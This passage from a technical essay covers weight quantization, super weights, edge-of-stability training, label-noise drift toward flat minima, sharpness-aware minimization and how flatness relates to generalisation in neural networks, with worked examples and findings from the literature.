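A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, called levels. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and the levels are evenly spaced over that range. The step between neighbouring levels is then 2/15, or about 0.133. Rounding to the nearest level moves a weight by at most half a step. If all errors up to that size are equally likely, the typical (root-mean-square) error is the step divided by √12, or about 0.038.

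If one weight is 10, the levels have to stretch from −10 to 10, so the step becomes 1.33 and the typical error 0.38, both ten times larger. The levels nearest zero are now −0.67 and 0.67, and every weight between −1 and 1 rounds to one of these two, which preserves its sign but loses its size.

The usual remedy is to divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own range. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) uses groups of 64, so an outlier makes the grid coarser for only 63 other weights. Each group also stores a 16-bit scale, which adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight, so the "4-bit" weights take 4.25 bits each. The MXFP4 format, which *BATQuant* (2026) describes, uses groups of 32. Its levels are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 times the scale, so they are closer together near zero.

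The errors are still large at 4 bits. *Bits or permutations?* reports signal-to-noise ratios for a small language model, and the table shows them converted into percentages.

| Bits | Typical error, relative to the typical weight | Weights that become exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 11% | 16% |

### Rounding after training and during it

The simpler approach, post-training quantization, is to train a network at high precision, usually 16 bits, and round the weights at the end. Methods such as GPTQ use sample inputs to choose the rounded values, so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. If the rounded network is still too inaccurate, developers can turn to quantization-aware training, which puts the rounding inside the training loop:

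1. Round the weights, but keep an unrounded copy.
2. Run some training examples through the rounded network and compute the loss.
3. Work out how the rounded weights should change, and make those changes to the unrounded copy.

Step 3 needs a workaround because rounding is a staircase function. A tiny change in the unrounded weight almost never changes the rounded one, so the true slope is zero nearly everywhere and training would stall. The straight-through estimator computes the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1. Small changes then accumulate in the unrounded copy until a weight rounds to a different level.

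For example, the grid above has levels at 0.2 and 0.333. Suppose a weight would ideally be 0.25. While the unrounded weight is 0.21, the network uses 0.2, which is too low, so training pushes the unrounded weight up. Once it passes the midpoint, 0.267, the network uses 0.333, which is too high, so training pushes it back down. The unrounded weight then hovers around the midpoint. In a larger network, other weights can adjust to whichever level this one rounds to.

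### Low precision in current models

*QUASAR* (2026) says that developers typically train models in high precision and serve them in low precision, though its source is a 2021 survey. Some developers now round during training as well. DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits, according to its December 2024 technical report. OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models (trained them further after they had learned to predict text) with most of the weights in the 4-bit format MXFP4, according to their August 2025 model card. Moonshot AI used 4-bit quantization-aware training when post-training Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025.

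Errors of 0.6% barely disturb a network, and *INT v.s. FP* (2025) found that 8-bit training nearly matched 16-bit training for a model with 1 billion parameters. Training at 4 bits exposes the network to much larger errors, but it can make the rounded network more accurate. In one experiment in *QATFactory* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning with 4-bit rounding in the loop scored 2.7 percentage points higher on five reasoning benchmarks than one trained by 16-bit reinforcement learning and then rounded. It is hard to say how common either practice is among the closed flagship models of 2026, because their developers publish little about training precision.

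### One grid is not an open set

The adaptation theorems assume that a function survives throughout an open set of parameters, where every constant can move a little in any direction. Rounding to a fixed grid instead maps each setting of the weights to a single rounded setting. The network only has to work at that rounded setting, and training can determine which one it is.

In the two-weight network, whose output is a·b·x, the weights (1, 1) lie exactly on the grid from −1 to 1, so rounding does no damage, although random noise in the weights would. If the step then grows by 2%, the outermost level moves to 1.02, both weights move with it, and the output becomes about 1.04x.

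The difference between random noise and rounding to a fixed grid also matters for larger networks. Random noise acts as a penalty on curvature only because its other effects average to zero. Rounding to a fixed grid involves no such averaging, so training can make the errors of different weights cancel without needing a flat region, let alone a feedback loop.

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) argues that quantization-aware training does favour flat minima, because rounding raises the loss more where the loss is sharply curved. *QGen* (2024) measured flatter loss landscapes in quantized image networks after adjusting for the size of their weights. Training could both favour flat minima and fit the network to particular rounding errors. While the weights are still moving, they cross many rounding boundaries, so their errors keep changing, much like noise. If the errors behaved like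 independent noise, they would raise the loss by an average of step²/24 times the Hessian trace, which measures total curvature. Once the weights settle, the network can fit the particular errors that remain.

### Other grids

Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quantization*, tested how much trained networks depend on the exact step between their rounded values. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 4-bit weights and activations (the signals between units), then changed the step by about 2%. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to below 10%.

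The drop is surprisingly large for such a small change, but a 2% change in the step moves the boundaries between levels more the farther they are from zero. On a grid whose levels are whole multiples of the step, the boundary between the sixth and seventh levels moves by 13% of a step. Many weights may also sit close to a boundary after training, as in the example above. If many of them switch levels at once, errors that used to cancel no longer do.

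Changing the number of bits causes similar problems. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) reports that weights trained for one bit-width often fail at others, and *Symmetry Regularization and Saturating Nonlinearity for Robust Quantization* (2022) describes the same failure in most quantization-aware methods.

Shkolnik and colleagues made networks tolerate many rounding grids by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty pushes each layer's weights from their usual bell-shaped distribution towards an even spread with few outliers. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, when they rounded its weights after training.

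| Weight precision | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| 4 bits | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| 3 bits | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| 2 bits | 10.3% | 64.2% |

They also offer a proof that evenly spread weights are less sensitive to the step size. The printed proof can't be right, because it gives the rounding error a negative second derivative at its minimum. A direct calculation for 4 bits also contradicts the claim, since near the best step, the same small change in the step adds about five times as much error for evenly spread weights as for bell-shaped ones. But evenly spread weights have a smaller rounding error at the best step than bell-shaped weights of the same typical size, whatever the number of bits, which may be why the penalty helps.

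A simple internal arrangement can therefore make a network tolerate a range of rounding grids, in this case without losing accuracy. The researchers had to train for it explicitly, since the ordinarily trained networks didn't have it and rounding during training had not given ResNet-18 the same tolerance.

Another option is to train on several grids at once. *Quantization Robust Federated Learning for Efficient Inference on Heterogeneous Devices* (2022) defines this objective as the sum of the losses at each bit-width in a chosen set. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) describes MatQuant, which uses the fact that the first two bits of a 4-bit integer form a 2-bit integer, so one stored model contains its own coarser versions. *MatGPTQ* (2026) optimizes such a nested model after training instead. These methods are closer to the theorems' condition, but they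 still cover only a few grids, and their objective is a low total loss rather than the exact survival that the theorems require.

Training with the same rounding that the final model will use also doesn't always give the best result. For one 4-bit format, *QATFactory* found that models run with both weights and activations rounded generally did better if training had rounded only the weights.

### Random noise

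Coarse rounding during training can make a network somewhat tolerant of random noise in its parameters. *QS4D* (2025) added Gaussian noise to the parameters of trained state-space models, which process a sequence by updating an internal state. Full-precision models and those trained at 8 to 10 bits lost performance quickly, while those trained at lower precision degraded more slowly. The models with the coarsest rounding performed worse without noise but could overtake the others when the noise was strong. This is consistent with networks learning to tolerate errors about as large as those they met in training.

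This tolerance has limits. In *Noisy Machines* (2020), a ResNet-18 trained at 4 bits classified 92.9% of test images correctly without noise. Adding noise sharply reduced its accuracy, but less so after the researchers retrained it with noise. *QS4D* also found that noise during training helped, even when models were already being trained with coarse rounding.

*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared quantized language models with their full-precision originals on writing code. The quantized versions generally withstood added weight noise better, although the scores of both versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell almost to zero at the highest noise level. Part of such an advantage could come from the rounding itself. If software rounds the weights again after adding the noise, any noise too small to push a weight across a rounding boundary disappears.

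### Does more training make rounding more harmful?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted formulas to more than 465 training runs. For rounding after training, the added loss was roughly

damage ≈ C × (D^p / N^q) × e^(−P/γ)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after rounding, and C, p, q and γ are fitted constants. Damage grows as the bits run out, which is easy to understand. Each bit removed doubles the step, so if the loss rises with the square of the error, the damage roughly quadruples.

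Surprisingly, the more data (D) a model of a given size had trained on, the more rounding hurt it, and eventually more training made the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, which then tolerate less error. Springer and colleagues later found the same pattern when they added random noise to the weights.

For rounding during training, Kumar and colleagues treated a low-precision network as a smaller one, with an effective size of

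N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is a separate fitted constant. If γ were 3 bits, for instance, a network with 4-bit weights would perform like a full-precision network with 74% as many parameters, and one with 8-bit weights like a network with 93%. On this account, a network that trains with rounding gives up some capacity.

The later papers *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) and *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) still use an effective parameter count for training at low precision. The second paper adds that rounding can also leave an error in the training process, which does not necessarily shrink with more training.

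In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) seriously challenged the claim about data. They followed six families of open language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, through training on up to 15 trillion tokens, and rounded the weights of hundreds of saved versions to 3 or 4 bits. The damage depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, rounding damage rose early on, stayed fairly steady through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

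In some of these runs, such as OLMo2, the developers switched to better data just as they sharply cut the learning rate, so the runs alone can't separate the two effects. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a 160-million-parameter model themselves and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The damage was similar each time. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' analysis with two schedules. When the learning rate declined gradually over the whole run, damage grew with data, as Kumar and colleagues had found. When it stayed constant and then dropped at the end, damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the 160-million-parameter one.

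This means that Kumar and colleagues' formula partly reflects the schedule they chose, so it shouldn't be used to predict damage in models trained differently. Data may still matter, since the smaller model did become somewhat more fragile.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found ways to reduce the damage from rounding. When two models had similar loss before rounding, rounding raised the loss less in the one trained with the larger learning rate, even though it moved that model's weights further. Averaging the weights from several points in a run with a constant learning rate gave the best 3-bit model, better than any they made by lowering the learning rate.

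Large training steps plausibly act as perturbations themselves. While the steps are large, the network has to stay where such changes to its weights do little harm. When they shrink, it can settle where it is more sensitive to changes. The curvature of the loss did rise as the learning rate fell, although the researchers present the causal link as a hypothesis. If it is right, a network can lose its tolerance of parameter changes within the same training run, once the changes that maintained that tolerance become small.

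### A single weight that a model can't lose

Rounding changes nearly all the weights slightly. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead set one particular weight in Llama-7B to zero, which was enough to make the model write gibberish.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
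| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain the super weight's importance. Yu and colleagues found one to six such weights in each model they list. All were in the part of an MLP layer that writes its output back to the rest of the network, usually in an early layer.

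The super weight multiplies an already large signal and produces an enormous activation, which later layers carry along unchanged. Removing the weight shrinks that activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in some other way. Removing the weight also makes the model favor common words over meaningful ones. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

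McGrath and colleagues' language model partly made up for the loss of an entire attention layer, but Llama-7B can't make up for the loss of one of its 7 billion weights. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that training generally produces backups. Ordinary training never sets the Llama-7B weight to zero, so it doesn't reward having a backup. Rounding might not reward one either. Under the grouping scheme in *Bits or permutations?*, the largest weight in each group falls exactly on a rounding level, so a super weight that is the largest in its group barely changes.

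*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues' method had identified. In Llama-3-8B, removing three weights cut accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.8% to 25.1%, which is chance level. In each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, removing the two largest weights had no effect. This search probably missed some super weights, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that they needn't be the largest, and Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to Llama-3-8B, which did collapse.

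Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks called experts, offer better evidence of a difference. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched several of these models for super weights, using the activations that mark such weights and not just their size. Removing the candidates made Qwen3-MoE incoherent, but three other models could still write normally. The test was informal and appeared on a company blog. Wesel suspects that methods for spreading work evenly over the experts prevent any one weight from becoming indispensable, and that Qwen3 applies them more loosely, but he did not test this.

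Such models can still depend on very few parts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model's average score fell from 70.2% to 55.0%. Wesel found the critical weights in the same three experts. Removing 10 of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts lowered its average score on reasoning tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, while removing random experts made almost no difference.

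Enormous activations can also be avoided by adding a gate that lets the network turn down the output of each attention head, as *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) does. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), this cut the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. Qwen3-Next has such gates, and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) lists them among the reasons it should be easier to quantize than its predecessors. Gated models might still depend on single weights, since restoring the activation in Llama-7B undid less than half of the damage from removing one. Removing candidate weights from a gated model, as Yu and colleagues did with Llama-7B, would show whether it does.

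## Gradient descent and flat minima

Ordinary gradient descent changes a network's weights at every step, even without removing units, adding noise or rounding. A network can only settle where it tolerates these changes. Theory and experiments suggest that this could favour flat minima in two ways. Training with large steps can't settle where the loss curves too sharply, and noise in the training targets makes a network drift towards lower total curvature.

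### Steps too large for the valley

Suppose the loss along one direction is c·x²/2, where x is the displacement from the minimum and c is the curvature. The slope is c·x, so a gradient descent step with step size h changes x to (1 − hc)·x. If c is below 2/h, the factor 1 − hc lies between −1 and 1, and the distance to the minimum shrinks. If c is above 2/h, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it. With h = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at a curvature of 25 the distance grows by half at every step.

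In the two-weight network, where every pair with ab = 1 is perfect, the loss at each perfect pair curves in only one direction, with curvature a² + b². With h = 0.1, training can't settle at (10, 0.1), where the curvature is about 100. It can settle at (2, 0.5), where it is 4.25, or at (1, 1), where it is 2. The limit rules out the sharpest solutions but does not select among the others.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that real networks reach this limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples and so has no randomness, and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. The sharpness kept rising as long as it was below 2/h. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. With steps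 of a practical size, it rose to 2/h and then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuated but fell in the long run. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

Gradient descent here moves towards sharper regions, not flatter ones, until its step size prevents further sharpening. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through a run, raising the sharpness limit from 200 to 300, sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit. This fits Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' finding that language models became more sensitive to rounding when the learning rate fell.

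Cohen and colleagues don't know why sharpness rises. It rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it typically drops at the end of training. When each step uses a random batch of examples, sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. The theory of large steps is also incomplete. According to *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026), earlier analyses of large-step training that follow two-layer networks from the start assume that a straight boundary can separate the classes.

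### What one step does to the balance

In the two-weight network, we can follow a step exactly. Let e be the target minus the output. A step changes a to a + h·e·b and b to b + h·e·a. When we square both and subtract, the cross terms cancel, leaving

new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − h²e²)

Each gradient descent step with a nonzero error e shrinks the imbalance a² − b², provided that h·e is not too large. Where the error is zero, the curvature is √((a² − b²)² + 4), so a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum.

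If the steps are tiny, h² is so small that the imbalance hardly changes during training. A network that starts at (3, 0.1) ends near (3.02, 0.33), about as unbalanced as it began. This is an instance of a general result, which *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) attributes to Kunin and colleagues, that symmetries such as rescaling give exact conservation laws in the limit of infinitely small steps. The final weights then retain information about where training started.

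If the steps are too large for the valley, the error grows, and a large error quickly reduces the imbalance. Training can therefore move to a flatter part of the valley and settle there instead of diverging. In simple models like this one, the final curvature is often well below the limit of 2/h, whereas in real networks it is just below the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function for which the final curvature is close to the limit, and proved why.

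### Drift from noisy labels

Without noise, the error goes to zero and the balancing stops. Label noise prevents this by adding a fresh random number to the target at every step.

Suppose the target in the two-weight network is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, and h = 0.1. At (2, 0.5) the output is 1, so the error is 0.5 or −0.5. The next step moves the weights to (2.025, 0.6) if the target is 1.5 and to (1.975, 0.4) if it is 0.5. The output is now above or below 1, but the imbalance has fallen from 3.75 to 3.741 in both cases. Later steps move the output back towards 1 without restoring the lost imbalance. The table shows the result if every error has the same size.

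| Steps | Imbalance | Perfect pair with this imbalance | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | (2.00, 0.50) | 4.25 |
| 500 | 1.07 | (1.29, 0.77) | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | (1.08, 0.93) | 2.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | (1.01, 0.99) | 2.00 |

Without label noise, the network would stay at (2, 0.5) forever.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared error. Their result uses the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. A perfect solution attracts training with label noise only if no nearby perfect solution has a lower average. At a perfect fit this average is proportional to the Hessian trace, so training drifts along the set of perfect solutions towards a lower trace.

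The drift arises because label noise keeps moving the weights back and forth across the valley. For small steps, the variance of this movement is about h·σ²/(2B) in every direction where the loss curves, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the number of examples in a batch. Putting this variance into the expected-loss formula gives a penalty of h·σ²/(4B) times the Hessian trace. Label noise during training therefore acts like noise added to the weights. In the example, the weights fluctuate by about 0.11.

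After each disturbance, the gradient pulls a single network back, on average to a slightly flatter place, so the network gradually drifts towards flatter regions. A small population evolving on a neutral set has no similar drift towards robustness, because it is as likely to step towards robust genotypes as away from them.

Blanc and colleagues' result covers only tiny movements around a solution. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to long distances and to larger steps, up to the stability limit. They show that a smooth network that starts close to a perfect fit will move near a point where the loss plus a curvature penalty stops falling. Despite the title, this point need not be the flattest solution. The penalty also connects label noise with the edge of stability. A curvature c adds c/4 to the penalty when steps are small,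 but its contribution grows without bound as c approaches 2/h, where h is the step size. With h = 0.1, a curvature of 2 contributes 0.53, close to the 0.5 given by c/4, while a curvature of 19 contributes 15 instead of 4.75.

Damian and colleagues tested this on the image classifier ResNet-18, starting from two sets of weights that fitted every training image but did badly on new ones. The first set classified 76% of new images correctly. The second, from a network first trained to memorise random labels, classified 48% correctly. They then continued training while flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The trace fell and accuracy on new images rose. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary training from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it.

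### When the noise is uneven

Most developers train with SGD or a variant of it, without label noise, so the noise comes from the random choice of examples. If a network fits every example perfectly, the gradient and this noise both vanish, so nothing makes the weights drift. Damian and colleagues give an example in which batch noise sends the weights around a cycle forever, so there is no fixed quantity that this noise always reduces.

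Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to training on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with a target slightly above the true value and once with a target slightly below it. Noise should therefore persist whenever no network can fit the data perfectly. No network can fit text perfectly, because the same opening words can have many continuations. But some words are much easier to predict than others, so the noise is uneven, and uneven noise does not necessarily favour flatness.

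Suppose one hidden unit with incoming weight a feeds two outputs, a·b with target 1 and a·c with target 3. The Hessian trace at a perfect fit is 2a² + b² + c², which reaches its minimum of about 8.9 when a is about 1.5. Training with small steps and equal label noise on both outputs leads to this minimum. If only the first output has label noise, training equalizes a and b regardless of c. It ends at a = b = 1 and c = 3, where the trace is 12.

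*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) describes a general rule that, among perfect solutions, SGD tends toward those where the gradient varies least from batch to batch, which are not always the flattest. In four kinds of model, making the label noise more uneven led to sharper solutions.

Adam, a common optimiser for language models, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that under label noise it reduces a different quantity from SGD, closer to a penalty that favours sparse weights. SGD can favour sparsity too. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites evidence that gradient noise draws training towards simpler subnetworks. This may be partly because, in the step formula, the noise in a is proportional to b and the noise in b is proportional to a, so a unit whose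 weights are both near zero receives hardly any noise and tends to stay there. Multiplicative mutations made Friedlander and colleagues' networks sparse in much the same way, and the sparsity does not come from tolerating the perturbation in either case.

### Training against the worst nearby change

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) makes tolerance of weight changes an explicit goal. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it to help networks generalise, meaning do well on examples outside the training set. Its objective is the highest loss that any weight change up to a chosen length ρ can cause. Finding the worst change exactly is too expensive, so each step approximates it:

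1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
3. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the new gradient.

At a perfect solution, the worst weight change of length ρ raises the loss by about ρ²/2 times the largest curvature. A random change of the same length usually does far less damage. Suppose a network has a million weights and its loss curves in only one direction, with a curvature of 100. A change of length 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.5. A random change of that length raises it by only half a millionth on average, so training with random noise would barely reveal this weakness.

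The details of SAM affect which kind of curvature it reduces. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) uses a version that takes one example at a time, because this version provably favours a low Hessian trace. With one example and one output, the loss at a perfect fit curves in only one direction, so the largest curvature equals the trace. Averaging over examples gives the trace for the whole dataset.

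SAM comes closer to the adaptation theorems' condition than the other training methods do, because its objective covers every direction in a small region around the weights. But it only rewards a low loss, while the theorems assume exact survival, which most networks cannot achieve. If the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units, raising all the weights in that sum by 1% raises the output by 1%, however the earlier layers are arranged. A classifier's choice of label can survive such a change exactly, because it depends only on which output is largest. A margin between the largest output and the others protects that choice, as a margin does for the voting genes in simulated networks.

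### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that most measures of flatness are poor indicators of what a network has learned. They considered networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. As in linear networks, scaling a ReLU's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor doesn't change the function, but it can make the minimum much sharper, as when weights of (1, 1) become (10, 0.1). Any such network that generalises well therefore has arbitrarily sharp versions that generalise equally well.

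The objection works in only one direction. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) notes that rescaling can't make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat, because sharpness is lowest when the two layers are balanced. When ab = 1, the curvature can be arbitrarily high but never below 2. We can't conclude much from a network being sharp, but being the flattest perfect solution could still constrain the network.

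Another reply is to use a measure that rescaling can't change. Adaptive sharpness, the best-known example, allows each weight to change in proportion to its own size. All the perfect pairs in the two-weight network then score the same, as they did under proportional noise. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested whether such measures predict performance in modern networks, mostly transformers. The measures didn't correlate well with generalisation and correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, the sharper networks made fewer errors on unusual data.

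*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) corrects the curvature with the Fisher matrix, which records how much each weight change alters the network's predictions, and offers a proof that SGD favours minima that are flat by this measure. The proof assumes that every weight change alters the predictions, which rescaling does not. A deeper problem seems to arise with squared error. At a perfect fit, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are proportional under the standard definitions, so if the Fisher matrix has an inverse, the corrected sharpness is the same at every perfect solution and SGD can't favour solutions that are flatter by this measure.

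The right measure of sharpness depends on the question. To find out what a process does to the weights, we need a measure that matches the process's perturbations. Label noise, for example, moves the two-weight network from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1), but a scale-invariant measure has the same value at both points. Such a measure is what we need for comparing what two networks have learned, because it ignores rescaling. Even then, some functions are inherently sharper than others. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that a tighter boundary between two classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly.

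### Flat solutions with few independent signals

Differences in generalisation can still be evidence of differences in structure. If two networks fit the training data perfectly but differ on new examples, they compute different functions, so their parameters must differ by more than a rescaling that leaves the function unchanged.

*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest positive result. The task is to reconstruct a large table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of all the entries, with known random weights. The true table has low rank, meaning that a few independent patterns generate all of it. The model is a product of two matrices, like a linear network with one hidden layer, and may have many more hidden units than it needs. In that case, infinitely many parameter settings fit the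 measurements, and most of them give the wrong table.

Ding and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every flattest perfect solution gives exactly the right table. The number of measurements has to be at least some constant times the rank times the table's longer side. The proof has four main steps:

1. At a perfect fit, the Hessian trace (suitably scaled for tables that aren't square) is a weighted sum of the squares of all the model's weights.
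2. For a given table, the smallest possible sum of squares is twice the table's nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of its independent patterns.
3. The flattest solutions therefore have the smallest weighted nuclear norm of all solutions that fit the measurements.
4. With enough random measurements, the weighting is nearly uniform, and earlier theorems show that the true table is the only one with the smallest norm.

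A small example of the effect is a two-by-two table where three entries are known to be 1 and the fourth is missing. For each possible value of the missing entry, the next table gives the lowest Hessian trace of any model that produces it.

| Missing entry | Independent patterns | Lowest Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 8.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.00 |

The flattest model fills in a 1, and it is the only one that makes do with a single pattern. (For large tables with missing entries, Ding and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, though their experiments suggest that it is exact.)

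This is a necessity theorem, and like Mianjy and colleagues' theorem about dropout, it assumes an optimum rather than exact survival. It shows that the table must have low rank and that the two layers must be nearly balanced. Flatness does not determine how many hidden units carry a pattern. One unit with weights (1, 1) has a trace of 2, and so do ten identical units that each contribute a tenth of the output, although dropout would favour the ten units.

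Training with label noise can find these solutions. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed large without noise, but with noise it also fell to zero, though much more slowly, as one would expect from a drift along the set of solutions that fit the training data perfectly.

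The evidence for nonlinear networks is more mixed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) found that SAM lowers the rank of the features, the hidden activity that a network computes from its inputs. SAM had this effect in several types of image network and in a model trained on images with text. Ordinary training also lowers the rank, but by much less. However, imposing a low rank directly did not make the networks generalise better, so low rank may be a side effect of SAM rather than the reason it helps.

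Blanc and colleagues study a two-layer network with S-shaped units that learns a single example. They prove that at any solution where training with label noise can settle, every hidden unit is either off or belongs to one of at most two groups, however many units the network has. All the units in a group make the same contribution. The effect requires at least two layers of trainable weights. With only one, the output is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the loss has the same curvature everywhere and no solution is flatter than another.

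### From weight changes to input changes

In living things, tolerance of mutations often comes with tolerance of noise and environmental change. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, found a mathematical reason to expect something similar in neural networks. The first layer multiplies each input by a weight. A unit that computes w·x can't distinguish a small change in w from a suitable small change in x, since both just change the product. If the output hardly responds to changes in the first layer's weights, it should therefore hardly respond to changes in the inputs. For squared error at a perfect fit, this gives

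average squared slope in the inputs ≤ (W²/X²) × Hessian trace

where W is the size of the first layer (the most it can stretch an input) and X is the length of the shortest training input. Ma and Ying trained two image classifiers with various learning rates and batch sizes and found that sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs were strongly correlated. Large steps and small batches tended to reduce both.

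The guarantee depends on the size of the first layer. In the two-weight network, where the first weight in each pair multiplies the input, the squared slope is 1 for every perfect pair. The formula gives a useful upper bound of 2 at (1, 1), but at (10, 0.1) the bound is 10,001, which is too loose to be useful. So a flat minimum with a modest first layer implies that the function is smooth around the training inputs. Tolerance of input changes does not imply tolerance of weight changes, because a smooth function can have very sharp weights.

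### Flat networks that memorise

Wen and colleagues found networks that were as flat as possible but had learned nothing useful. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples out of about a billion possible inputs.

One perfect solution uses four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and gives the correct output for every input. Another uses 100 units, each of which responds to one training example and no other input, so it outputs zero for every input outside the training set. If the hidden units have biases (adjustable thresholds for switching on), both solutions have the lowest possible Hessian trace.

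They tie because the trace adds up the damage example by example. In both networks each training example activates exactly one unit. Let p be that unit's activity, q its outgoing weight, and s the length of the input after adding an extra 1 for the bias. The output is pq, and its squared gradient with respect to the weights is

p² + q²s²

For an output of 1 or −1, this is at least 2s, which is about 11 here, and both networks can reach that value for every example, whether or not other examples use the same unit. Flatness therefore does not favour sharing units, even though sharing distinguishes the network that learned the rule from the one that memorised the answers.

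Small changes to the architecture reverse the result. Wen and colleagues also tested simplified forms of BatchNorm, which rescales each unit's activity by its typical size over the training examples, and LayerNorm, which rescales the activity of the whole layer for each example.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias | Yes | Yes |
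| With bias | No | No |
| With simplified BatchNorm | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified LayerNorm | No | Yes |

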